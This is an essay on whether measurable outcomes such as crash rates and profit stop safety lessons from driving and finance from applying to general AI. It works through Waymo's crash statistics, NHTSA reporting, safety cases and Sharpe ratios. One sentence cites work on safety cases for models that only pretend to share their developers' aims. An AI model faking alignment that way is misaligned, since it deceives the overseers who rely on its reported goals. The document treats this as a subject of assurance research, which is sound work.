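# Do measurable outcomes such as profit and crash rates make safety lessons from finance and driving inapplicable to general AI?

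## The argument and what an outcome measure must do

Assurance is the work of giving justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe, before and during its use. Engineers have long done this for aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants, and AI developers and regulators now ask what it would take to do the same for artificial intelligence. Finance and driving are obvious places to look for guidance, because both already let software make decisions that can ruin or kill people, and both measure the results. Banks record their daily losses, and road authorities record how many people die on their roads each year. These figures are outcome measures, which are counts or sums of what a system actually caused.

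General AI, meaning systems that perform many kinds of task for many users, has no outcome measure comparable to profit or crash rates. The term covers large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to generate their own, and the agents that developers build on them. If a chatbot gives slightly bad advice to a million people, there is no equivalent of the police report that records a car crash. Some therefore argue that it is a mistake to borrow safety practices from trading floors or robotaxis, because people can count failures in those fields but not in general AI.

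### The premises

Step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. Assurance in finance and driving works because people measure the outcomes.
2. People do not measure the outcomes of general AI in this way, and for many harms they could not.
3. A safety lesson from a field with measured outcomes holds only in other fields with measured outcomes.
4. Therefore the safety lessons of finance and driving do not carry over to general AI.

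The conclusion depends on the third premise, which usually goes unstated. The first premise has an obvious appeal. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) presents ten principles for building AI and cites the driverless-taxi company's safety data as validation. Waymo's cars do have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers on the same roads. But a good crash record shows only that Waymo's approach worked as a whole. It doesn't show which of the ten principles made the cars safer, or that Waymo could have found those principles only by counting crashes.

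The conclusion also has a strong and a weak reading. The strong reading is that no safety lesson from finance or driving carries over to general AI, while the weak reading rules out only the lessons that rest on a measured harm rate. For example, a city might let a robotaxi company expand once its injury rate per million miles has stayed below that of human drivers. The city could not apply that rule without a measured rate. It might also require a tested way for a police officer or firefighter to take charge of a stopped car, and it could impose that requirement before the first crash. One sound lesson like the firefighter rule is enough to refute the strong reading, but no number of them would refute the weak one. How much the weak reading excludes depends on how many practices need a rate.

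### Rates, benchmarks and stand-ins

A raw count of harms supports very little. It must be converted to a rate by dividing it by exposure, the amount of use during which the harms occurred, such as miles driven, trading days or conversations. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put American road deaths at about 35,000 a year, which works out at a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. The rate must then be compared with a benchmark rate, which is the harm rate of the alternative. For driverless cars, the alternative is usually human drivers on the same roads.

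Choosing the benchmark takes judgement, even when the harm is as easy to count as road deaths. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a target of one death per billion miles, about ten times better than human drivers, but doubt that the public would accept it. They quote Herbert Diess, then chief executive of Volkswagen, who thought that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, though the country has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year. They describe a target of 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers as widely accepted.

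When people cannot measure an outcome, or have not yet done so, they use a proxy measure, which is something easier to observe that stands in for the outcome. For example, GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam. In their essay on AI as "normal technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the score is weak evidence of the model's ability to practise law, because the exam tests knowledge of the subject more than the skills lawyers use at work.

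Narrow systems have bad proxies too. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the test data included information that revealed the answer. Hospitals can count sepsis cases, but this protected nobody until someone compared the tool's predictions with the actual cases.

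### Seven conditions

For a count of harms to support a claim about future safety, seven things have to hold.

1. People can define the harm and see it. Laboratory tests and scans reveal liver damage from a drug.
2. They can trace it to the system. Investigators can usually establish whether a car's software caused a crash, and can rarely establish whether a social media feed made a teenager depressed.
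3. They know the exposure. Fifty crashes in a million miles are alarming, and fifty in a billion are not.
4. The harm happens often enough for them to estimate its rate. Dented bumpers do; airliner crashes hardly do.
5. The news arrives soon enough to act on. A trading desk learns of most losses within the day, while a cancer from a new drug may take years to appear.
6. The record resembles the future. A robotaxi fleet with a clean record in one city may meet an unfamiliar kind of bus in the next.
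7. Nobody can easily manipulate the count. A company that decides for itself which knocks are crashes can improve its rate without improving its driving.

A field can meet some of these conditions and miss others, but Premise 2 treats measurement as something a field either has or lacks. Los Angeles Times' *Waymos save lives. So why are some people still skeptical?* (2026), an opinion piece that favours the cars, concedes that the counts of serious crashes are small and that the data cover only mapped city streets. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), an opinion piece from the opposing side, points out that crash statistics don't count a car that blocks an ambulance. Finance measures its losses promptly and exactly, yet in 2008 the past record was a poor guide to what came next.

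The condition about frequency weakens premise 1 the most, as aviation shows. Aircraft regulators want catastrophic failures to be so rare that none should occur in the working life of all aeroplanes of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby translate this into about one failure in a billion hours. If all we know about a system is that it has run for *n* hours without failing, the best available estimate gives it roughly even odds of running another *n* hours without failure. To show by testing alone that a system meets the aviation standard, engineers would therefore need about a billion hours, which is around 115,000 years for one copy or more than a century for a thousand copies running side by side.

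Regulators certify airliners anyway, because engineers provide other evidence. They identify the hazards, eliminate or contain them, and document why they believe they have succeeded. This document is called an assurance case or, when the claim is about safety, a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that, given such prior confidence, *n* failure-free hours support a forecast of about 10*n* more. If the first year of service amounts to 100,000 hours, 10,000 hours of testing would cover it, and experience from that year helps to justify the next. The measured outcome still matters, but as a later check on confidence that came mostly from other evidence.

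AI may not be able to use this route. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that systems built on machine learning do not qualify for the tenfold bonus, because nobody understands how a neural network works internally well enough to write the traditional kind of case. This is a serious obstacle to borrowing from aviation, but it applies to driverless cars as much as to chatbots, so it doesn't support an argument that separates the two by whether people can count the harm.

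### Who holds what

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a full defence of premise 2. It argues that in finance, public health and environmental regulation, history or theory supplies at least part of the list of things that can go wrong. A regulator who worries that a new drug harms the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and how serious it is, but needs to find out how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI, the most capable general systems, many possible harms have not happened and nobody has thought of them, so analysts lack a list of harms to assign probabilities to. The blog post *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* raises a similar worry about safety research, that researchers might be unable to tell whether they have reduced the danger.

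Carpenter and colleagues call the traditional frameworks "inapposite without significant adaptation", but they do not conclude that the frameworks are inapplicable. A large part of the adaptation they propose comes from finance. They want insurance underwriters to estimate the probability of, and losses from, catastrophes that other teams have imagined, much as American insurers already estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks.

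*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) examines what developers do in the meantime. Older safety-critical industries define acceptable risk by the severity and likelihood of harm. In the British nuclear industry, for example, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. Capability is a proxy for risk. It indicates that a harm is possible but often leaves out the circumstances that make it likely, such as who might want to cause it. Ziosi and colleagues argue that without a concrete harm scenario behind the threshold, a developer finds it harder to justify the safeguards or judge how strict they should be.

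They also find a problem with the baselines used for comparison. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be at least as good overall as the existing state of the art. AI developers apply a similar idea, but their baselines shift and include human performance, their own previous model and a competitor's model. If each release is allowed to be slightly riskier than the last, every release can pass while the total risk climbs. Better outcome data would not solve this unless developers also agreed on a fixed baseline.

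Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish AI systems that have a specific job from general-purpose tools. When a system has a specific job, analysts can name its hazards and look for ways to contain them. The hazards of a general-purpose tool depend on how people use it, so its protections must be general too. They add that such a tool ought to meet a higher standard of assurance because many applications rely on it, even though assurance looks harder to achieve. On this view, a language model that a laboratory uses only to extract data from materials-science papers belongs with the specific systems, whatever else the same model can do. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar position by considering how easily harm can be traced to a product. Tracing it is fairly straightforward in transport and extremely hard in social media, and they expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media.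 The "general AI" of premise 2 therefore groups together uses that differ in how easily their hazards can be named and their harms traced, and the argument depends on exactly this.

Other writers apply lessons from driving to AI directly. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former senior safety adviser to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, offers five in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. They are that human errors move from driving to coding; failures are hard to predict; statistical guesses are a poor substitute for judgement; models need maintenance as the world changes; and a system can disrupt everything around it, as when stalled robotaxis hold up fire crews. She uses individual crashes as evidence throughout, but none of the five lessons requires a crash rate. Her weakest claim is that cars and chatbots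 fail alike because both rely on statistical guesswork. She made it in 2023 about much less capable language models. Her advice to maintain models and limit where they operate does not depend on that claim.

Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer also take driving as a guide to AI policy in the Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026), but they want less regulation where Cummings wants more. Congress failed to pass two driverless-car bills after 2017, and they think people died because of the delay. "Real-world results, not speculative fears, must dictate governance", they write. The weak conclusion applies strongly to this lesson, because the claim that delay led to deaths depends on comparing the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers. General AI as a whole has no such pair of numbers, so the driving record cannot show that delaying general AI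 would also lead to deaths.

People who work on safety cases borrow more narrowly from other industries, taking a method. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites aviation and nuclear power as precedents. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies established safety-assurance methods to a sample case about models that only pretend to share their developers' aims.

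### How harms become countable

Carpenter and colleagues, although they stress what is new about AI, write that harms in insurance, finance and public health became countable "only through institutional design". On their account, the measurability in premise 2 is not inherent in the harms. Medicine and pharmacology needed more than a century to develop the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems for counting different doctors' cases together. The car has a similar history. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in its early decades people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility, which means that few would have thought to trace a death to the vehicle's design.

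Some of this work has begun for general AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) sets out the choices in designing a reporting system, including who must report, to whom, whether the reporter can stay anonymous and what happens afterwards. The paper defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm as well as events that did. Because near misses are more common than rare disasters, including them gives investigators something to study sooner.

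A reporting system does not guarantee that anyone learns from the reports. In *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, Bauranov (2026) reviews NHTSA's incident database for the two years after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. He finds that robotaxis were still making the same dangerous move of driving on after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets. The industry had what it needed to see the problem, but he argues that it lacked aviation's habit of treating one company's crash as a lesson for all of them.

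Institutions can also count only the harms that somebody has thought of. People working on drug safety have had a century to add harms to their reporting forms, while AI developers replace their models within months. Premise 2 fairly describes many harms today in saying that people do not measure them as they measure crashes, but the claim that people could not do so needs a separate argument for each kind of harm.

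## How crashes are counted and what the counts show

The best evidence for premise 1 comes from driving. Police forces have kept crash records for decades, and Waymo publishes the crash record of its driverless taxis alongside that of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same places. Calculating these rates involves a series of choices, some of which could have changed the result.

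### From a collision to a report

The American count is based on reports required by the Standing General Order, which NHTSA issued in 2021 and has amended three times. The order requires about a hundred named companies to report crashes of vehicles that drive themselves or that help a driver with both steering and speed. It defines a crash as any physical impact with a road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A vehicle that touches nothing is also counted if its braking or steering contributed to a collision between others. The automation must have been running at some point in the 30 seconds before the impact, so a company can't avoid a report by handing control to a human at the last moment.

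NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the order, gives the current thresholds for driverless cars. A company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, or leaves a vehicle needing a tow. It reports lesser damage monthly, and only if the likely cost exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if its own car hit the other vehicle. The $1,000 threshold dates from June 2025. Before then, a company had to report a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. The report counts before and after that date therefore use different definitions of a reportable crash.

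Companies learn of driverless crashes quickly because the cars' cameras and sensors record them. Few other kinds of harm are recorded so well, but the records differ between manufacturers. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where the agency publishes the reports, warns that a manufacturer with good data links may report more crashes than a rival simply because it learns of more of them.

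The order does not require companies to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, and in 2026 the agency declined to add that requirement. NHTSA uses the order to detect defects early, not to make "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and it can still request mileage when it investigates a company. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Its competitors don't, so nobody outside those companies can work out their crash rates. Mileage is easy to count, and for most of the industry it is missing only because no rule requires companies to report it.

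Raw crash counts mislead without the distance driven. Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). But the service was also growing fast. In the first half of 2026, Waymo's cars drove about 29 million miles in Los Angeles, roughly three quarters of the distance they had driven there in all previous years. Of the 186 crashes on record for 2026 so far, 82 happened while the Waymo was standing still.

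### Choosing what to compare

A crash rate depends on how severe a crash must be to count. Minor collisions are common, but human drivers rarely report them, and they are a poor measure of danger. In 41% of the crashes Waymo reports, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile per hour. Deaths matter most, but they are too rare to give a reliable rate. Waymo therefore concentrates on three outcomes: any reported injury, an airbag going off, and "serious injury or worse", meaning that the police recorded someone as incapacitated or killed. It classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, including people in other cars, regardless of who was at fault.

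The human benchmark comes from police reports and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, not freeways. Waymo weights it by district because crowded areas have more crashes per mile and its cars spend more time in some areas than in others. The human rate of serious-injury crashes is 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco, so comparing the cars with a national average would have made them look too safe in Phoenix and not safe enough in San Francisco.

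Comparisons of crash rates can also mislead if one rate counts crashes and the other counts crashed vehicles. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. The rate was 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company counts its own crashed vehicles, so the second figure is the right comparison. A fleet that drove exactly as well as the average person would look nearly twice as dangerous if it were compared with the first.

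Waymo also has to allow for crashes that are never reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the human rate for any-injury crashes by 0.68, the share that is reported. This raises the human rate by almost half, to 3.77 per million miles. Waymo's own rate is 0.67, which is 82% lower. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower. Waymo doesn't make this correction for serious injuries, which if anything favours the human drivers.

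Some critics object that the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, while robotaxis are new and always sober. Insurance data suggest that the cars' age explains little of the gap. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. Researchers can't make the same comparison with sober drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive drunk. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

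Robotaxis also often travel empty, so there are fewer people inside to be hurt. Airbag deployments are a useful check on this because a Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off were 82% less frequent for Waymo than for human drivers, the same reduction as for injuries.

### Three serious crashes against 57

At the human rate of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, we would expect about 57 such crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo had about three, based on its published figures of 55 fewer crashes and a 94.82% reduction. Those figures imply 58 expected crashes instead of 57 because the rate of 0.21 is rounded. The city figures imply that two of the three crashes happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

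Three crashes is a small enough count that it could easily have been one or six by chance. Waymo accounts for this with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of any particular count of rare, independent events when the average is known. Here the average is unknown, so the count is used to find the range of averages that could plausibly have produced it. A true average of 0.62 crashes over this distance would give a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more, and a true average of 8.77 would give a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 0.62 to 8.77 crashes.

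Dividing this interval by the mileage gives a rate of about 0.002 to 0.032 serious-injury crashes per million miles. Compared with the 58 expected crashes, it represents a reduction of 85% to 99%. The top of the interval is 14 times the bottom, so the estimate of Waymo's serious-injury rate is imprecise. But the whole interval is far below the human rate, which is enough to show that Waymo's cars have fewer such crashes than human drivers do.

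The interval accounts only for chance, not missed cases. Waymo classifies serious injuries from police reports, and if it can't get a report in time, it marks the case as unknown. A missed case affects a total of three more than a total of 300. Even so, if Waymo had missed as many serious crashes as it found, the reduction would still be about 90%. Its rate would match that of human drivers only if it had missed dozens of crashes that put people in hospital, all of which it was legally required to report.

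### An independent count

Waymo's researchers have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the underlying data, but the results are still a company's account of its own product. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own count. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. People drove about 222 billion miles in the same places and years. Counting only crashes that a driver would typically report to the police, IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer per mile than human drivers.

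Most of the work went into making the reports comparable. The researchers removed hundreds of duplicates, then discarded about a quarter of the remaining records because the automation was off, the vehicle was not on a public road or no real crash had taken place. That left 736 crashes involving several companies. For each one, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They said yes if an airbag had gone off, for instance, and no if someone had complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22% of the crashes met this standard.

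Of those, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, and 64 of the 89 involved cars driving without a human supervisor. The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because only Waymo had supplied its mileage. Sixty-four crashes in 50 million miles is about 1.3 per million, and a 68% reduction implies that human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance. The Poisson interval for 64 crashes is 49 to 82, so the reduction could be between 59% and 75%, allowing only for chance variation in that count.

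The table sets IIHS's results, in the first column of figures, beside Waymo's own. Each figure is the difference from human drivers.

| Area | Police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Any injury, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | −68% | −82% | −95% |
| Phoenix | −76% | −71% | −90% |
| San Francisco | −35% | −90% | −94% |
| Los Angeles | −71% | −65% | −100% |
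| Austin | +4% | −84% | −100% |
| Atlanta | not covered | −87% | −100% |

San Francisco stands out, with a reduction of 35% in one study and 90% or more in the other. IIHS counted every police-reportable crash, including those that only damaged vehicles, while Waymo's figures here cover only crashes that hurt someone. Waymo's cars have 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers do, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A count that includes more minor rear-end crashes may therefore show a smaller advantage. The periods also differ, since Waymo's cars drove more than four fifths of the miles in its figures after IIHS's study period ended.

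The two studies agree where they measure nearly the same thing. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes overall, and Waymo found 82% fewer. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the independent IIHS study found a slightly larger reduction in all police-reportable crashes than Waymo found in injury crashes, which would be unexpected if Waymo were skewing its results in its own favor.

The extreme figures in the table deserve the least weight because they rest on little data. IIHS notes that its Austin sample was relatively small. In Atlanta, Waymo's 100% reduction in serious injuries means it had no serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had about two. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have roughly a one-in-seven chance of the same result.

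IIHS concludes that these cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale. Its president, David Harkey, adds that the current reporting system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. To reach their conclusion, the researchers had to sort the crashes by hand and rely on mileage data that one company had volunteered.

### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

The evidence on deaths is much thinner. The simplest test asks how far a fleet must drive without a single death before anyone can claim that its death rate is below some benchmark. Call the benchmark rate λ deaths per mile. At that rate, the chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − λ, and the chance of getting through *n* miles is (1 − λ) multiplied by itself *n* times. When λ is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−λ*n*). For 95% confidence, a fleet that was really no safer than the benchmark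 should have at most a 5% chance of passing by luck. Setting e^(−λ*n*) equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives:

*n* = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, uses the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With that rate, the formula gives 275 million miles, which a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover.

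This is the easiest version of the test because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage needed for harder questions and for more common harms, all at 95% confidence.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, after no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
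| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Estimating a death rate to within 20% takes so long because about 96 people would have to die in the fleet's crashes. The 11 billion miles in the last row give an 80% chance of detecting that a fleet is safer than human drivers if it is 20% safer. With 5 billion miles, the chance falls to 50%. If the fleet is only 5% safer, an 80% chance requires 215 billion miles.

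Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale. A hundred test cars would take about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. Waymo's taxis now drive nearly 100 million miles in six months, and at that rate would take a little over 50 years. The columns for injuries and crashes list far fewer miles, which Waymo has already driven. So the same fleet, with the same sensors and the same reporting order, has a well-supported injury record but no usable death rate. Deaths and injuries are both easy to see and define, but deaths happen far less often.

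### The fatal crashes so far

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are very close to the 275 million in the test, but they don't settle the question of deaths, because the test requires a record with no deaths. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) lists three fatal collisions involving Waymo's cars.

Waymo reported the first two to NHTSA. In January 2025, a human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind while it was stopped in traffic in San Francisco. The collision involved several vehicles and killed one person and a dog. Waymo's filing, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-9724*, gives its car's speed as 0 mph. In September 2025, a Waymo in Tempe, next to Phoenix, was slowing to turn into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian. The filing in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11713* gives its speed as 8 mph. Arizona Daily Star's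 *Data* reports that a motorcyclist ran into the back of the Waymo and fell into the road, where a passing driver hit him and drove off.

The third death happened in Dallas in August 2026. According to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's figures do not include this death because they end in June and cover five areas, none of which is Dallas.

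Waymo does not appear to have been at fault in any of the three crashes, and the same seems true of its serious-injury crashes in general. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes another in San Francisco, in the October before the first fatal crash, when an oncoming vehicle crossed the centre line and pushed an SUV into a Waymo waiting at a red light. This crash and the fatal ones in San Francisco and Tempe are probably the three, because Waymo's total consists of two crashes in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

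The national death rate includes people who died when a blameless driver's car was hit from behind. It would therefore be unfair to human drivers to say that Waymo's cars have caused no deaths in 271 million miles and so very nearly pass the test. If analysts leave out crashes that were not Waymo's fault, they must do the same for everyone else, and would need a different benchmark.

When every death is counted, the record is too small to show whether Waymo's death rate is above or below the national rate. At the national rate, 271.3 million miles would bring about three deaths, and there were two. The 95% interval on two deaths runs from about a twelfth of the national rate to almost two and a half times it. Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is below the national rate would take about 578 million miles with two deaths, or about 711 million with three. At the pace of early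 2026, Waymo could reach either distance within a few years, but each further death would increase the miles required.

The national rate is an imperfect benchmark. It includes freeways, heavy trucks and motorcycles, while Waymo's comparison covers passenger cars on city streets. Kalra and Paddock point out that leaving out motorcyclists' deaths would lower the human rate and so raise the mileage needed. The human rate also changes over time, and was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. Finally, the national figure counts each death once and divides the total by the miles of all vehicles, whereas a fleet's count includes every death in a crash involving one of its cars, so even an average fleet would seem to do worse than 1.09.

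Waymo agrees that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and does not report them separately. Instead, its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the vehicles with a simulated Waymo. The simulated Waymo avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This result is encouraging, but it is a proxy measure. The simulation covers only crashes that humans are known to cause, so it could not reveal a new kind of fatal crash that only a computer would cause.

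### Old miles and new software

A crash rate describes past driving, and the cars keep changing. Waymo pools all its driverless miles across software versions. It defends this on the grounds that smaller samples give weaker statistics, and that researchers routinely pool several manufacturers' versions of a technology such as automatic emergency braking. Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, objects in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that any change to the equipment, the software or the area of operation can undermine predictions from past data. An update could introduce a major fault the day after a company publishes an excellent record.

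Showing that new software has a lower serious-injury crash rate than human drivers takes much less driving than finding out whether it is worse than the software it replaced. By the 3/λ formula, about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash would show that the new version beats human drivers on that measure. If the whole fleet switched to the new version and drove at the pace of early 2026, about 17 million miles a month, it would cover that distance in less than a month. The old version had about one serious-injury crash every 90 million miles, or about two a year at that pace. If the update doubled that to four a year, it would take years to be confident that the rate had changed.

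Counting crashes with lesser injuries would give an earlier warning. The fleet should have about 11 injury crashes of any kind in a month, and a jump to 22 would probably be clear within a month or two. By then the update would already have caused a dozen or so extra crashes. The Poisson calculation also assumes that crashes are independent, which is reasonable for millions of human drivers but less so for thousands of cars that run the same program, because one fault can appear in all of them on the same day.

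Waymo's crash figures also cover some driving conditions poorly or not at all. None of the cities in the figures gets much snow, but the company plans to open in Denver before the end of 2026. Its benchmarks leave out freeways, where it has driven few miles. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction zones. The Arizona Daily Star found no crashes in NHTSA's data linked to freeway construction in Phoenix, so the company acted on the hazard there without waiting for a crash rate.

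### Harms that are not crashes

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car queried a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the arms were still out. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) attributes this account to federal investigators. Nobody was hurt, and no crash statistic includes the incident, though the local school district has reported several like it since the start of the school year.

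A camera on a bus could count these violations. Comparing them with human behaviour is harder. Five other vehicles passed the same bus while it was stopped, but a fair comparison would require knowing how many stopped buses human drivers meet and how many they illegally pass. Police crash records contain neither number.

Robotaxis also obstruct traffic. Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* describes clusters of Waymos standing motionless at San Francisco intersections in December 2025, after a power cut put out the traffic lights. If a stalled car holds up a fire engine and someone dies in the fire, investigators would have to estimate what the crew could have done in the lost minutes. Driving can therefore also cause the kind of delayed and indirect harm that premise 2 attributes to general AI.

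Crash counts miss some harm even when vehicles collide. NHTSA's order covers crashes that a driverless car contributed to without touching anyone. Waymo leaves these out of its comparison because police data on human drivers don't include them either. In Denver in August 2026, a driver hit a stopped vehicle and pushed it into a Waymo stopped ahead of it. The drivers said the Waymo had stopped for no reason, Waymo said it was giving way to a pedestrian, and the police fined the rear driver for following too closely. If the middle vehicle had stopped just short of the Waymo, the crash would not have qualified for the comparison, whether or not the Waymo had a good reason to stop.

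NHTSA has also declined to require reports of near misses, saying they would add to companies' burden. Wei and Heim's proposed reporting system for general AI would be broader in this respect than the existing one for cars.

### What a good average can hide

Koopman's main objection would stand even if the counts were complete. He asks readers to imagine that every car in America becomes driverless overnight and that road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. All 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, killed by cars speeding through red lights. Nobody would accept this result, despite the lower death toll. He uses the example, which he stresses is not a prediction, to show that safety also depends on who bears the risk and whether the cause is an obvious, avoidable fault.

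Koopman calls such concentrations of risk hot spots. He would require the cars to be no worse than human drivers on average, to avoid shifting risk onto any group of road users, to obey traffic law unless they have a good reason not to, and to avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver would, whoever is to blame. A company could not make up for failing one requirement by doing very well on another.

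According to Waymo's figures, its cars have 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do, 86% fewer that injure cyclists and 82% fewer that injure motorcyclists. There is no sign that passengers are safer at the expense of people outside the car. But a breakdown can reveal higher risk only in the groups and places it counts separately, and Waymo's does not separate children from adults or school zones from other streets.

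In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. She had run into the road from behind a tall SUV, and she had minor injuries. Waymo says that the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact, and that according to its model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Koopman's general criticism of this model is that it considers a driver's response only once the danger is visible. A careful driver might already have slowed down because of the school and the crowd of children. Crash statistics categorize the event as a pedestrian injury, which doesn't show which of these views is right.

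Waymo judges each new version of its software before release, against criteria set in advance, and gives its reasons in a safety case. It then uses the crash record to check whether that process worked, and does not claim that the record proves its cars safe enough. In principle this approach answers both of Koopman's objections, because a company can test new software before it drives on public roads, and can make safe behaviour around school buses a condition of release regardless of the average crash rate. In practice it depends on how well Waymo chose its criteria, and a low crash rate is only indirect evidence of that. Waymo's approach also counts against premise 1, because the company with the best outcome data in the industry uses other means to decide whether its cars are ready.

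## Why profit is a poor measure of risk

Trading firms keep better records of their results than any road authority keeps of crashes. Auditors check the firms' accounts and, fraud aside, losses don't go unrecorded as some crashes do. But safety depends on what could go wrong, and profit measures only what a firm gained. Profit is therefore a proxy for a strategy's safety, and it can fail as one even when every figure in the accounts is correct.

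### Luck

Investors often judge an investment's record by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average excess return (the return above the interest on cash) divided by its volatility. Volatility is the standard deviation of those excess returns, or roughly how far a typical year strays from the average. A fund that beats cash by 5% a year on average, with a volatility of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

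To find out whether the 5% could be luck, an analyst divides it by the uncertainty in the average. If each year is independent of the others, that uncertainty is the volatility divided by the square root of the number of years, *T*. The result is the t-statistic, and analysts usually want a value of about 2 before they rule out luck. FA Magazine's *Who's Got Talent* gives the short form:

*t* ≈ annual Sharpe ratio × √*T*

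After four years, the fund with a ratio of 0.5 has a t-statistic of about 1, which is weak evidence. It needs about 16 years to reach 2. Even then it has only a 50% chance of passing, because the measured average return will fall below the true one about half the time. For an 80% chance, the fund would need about 32 years.

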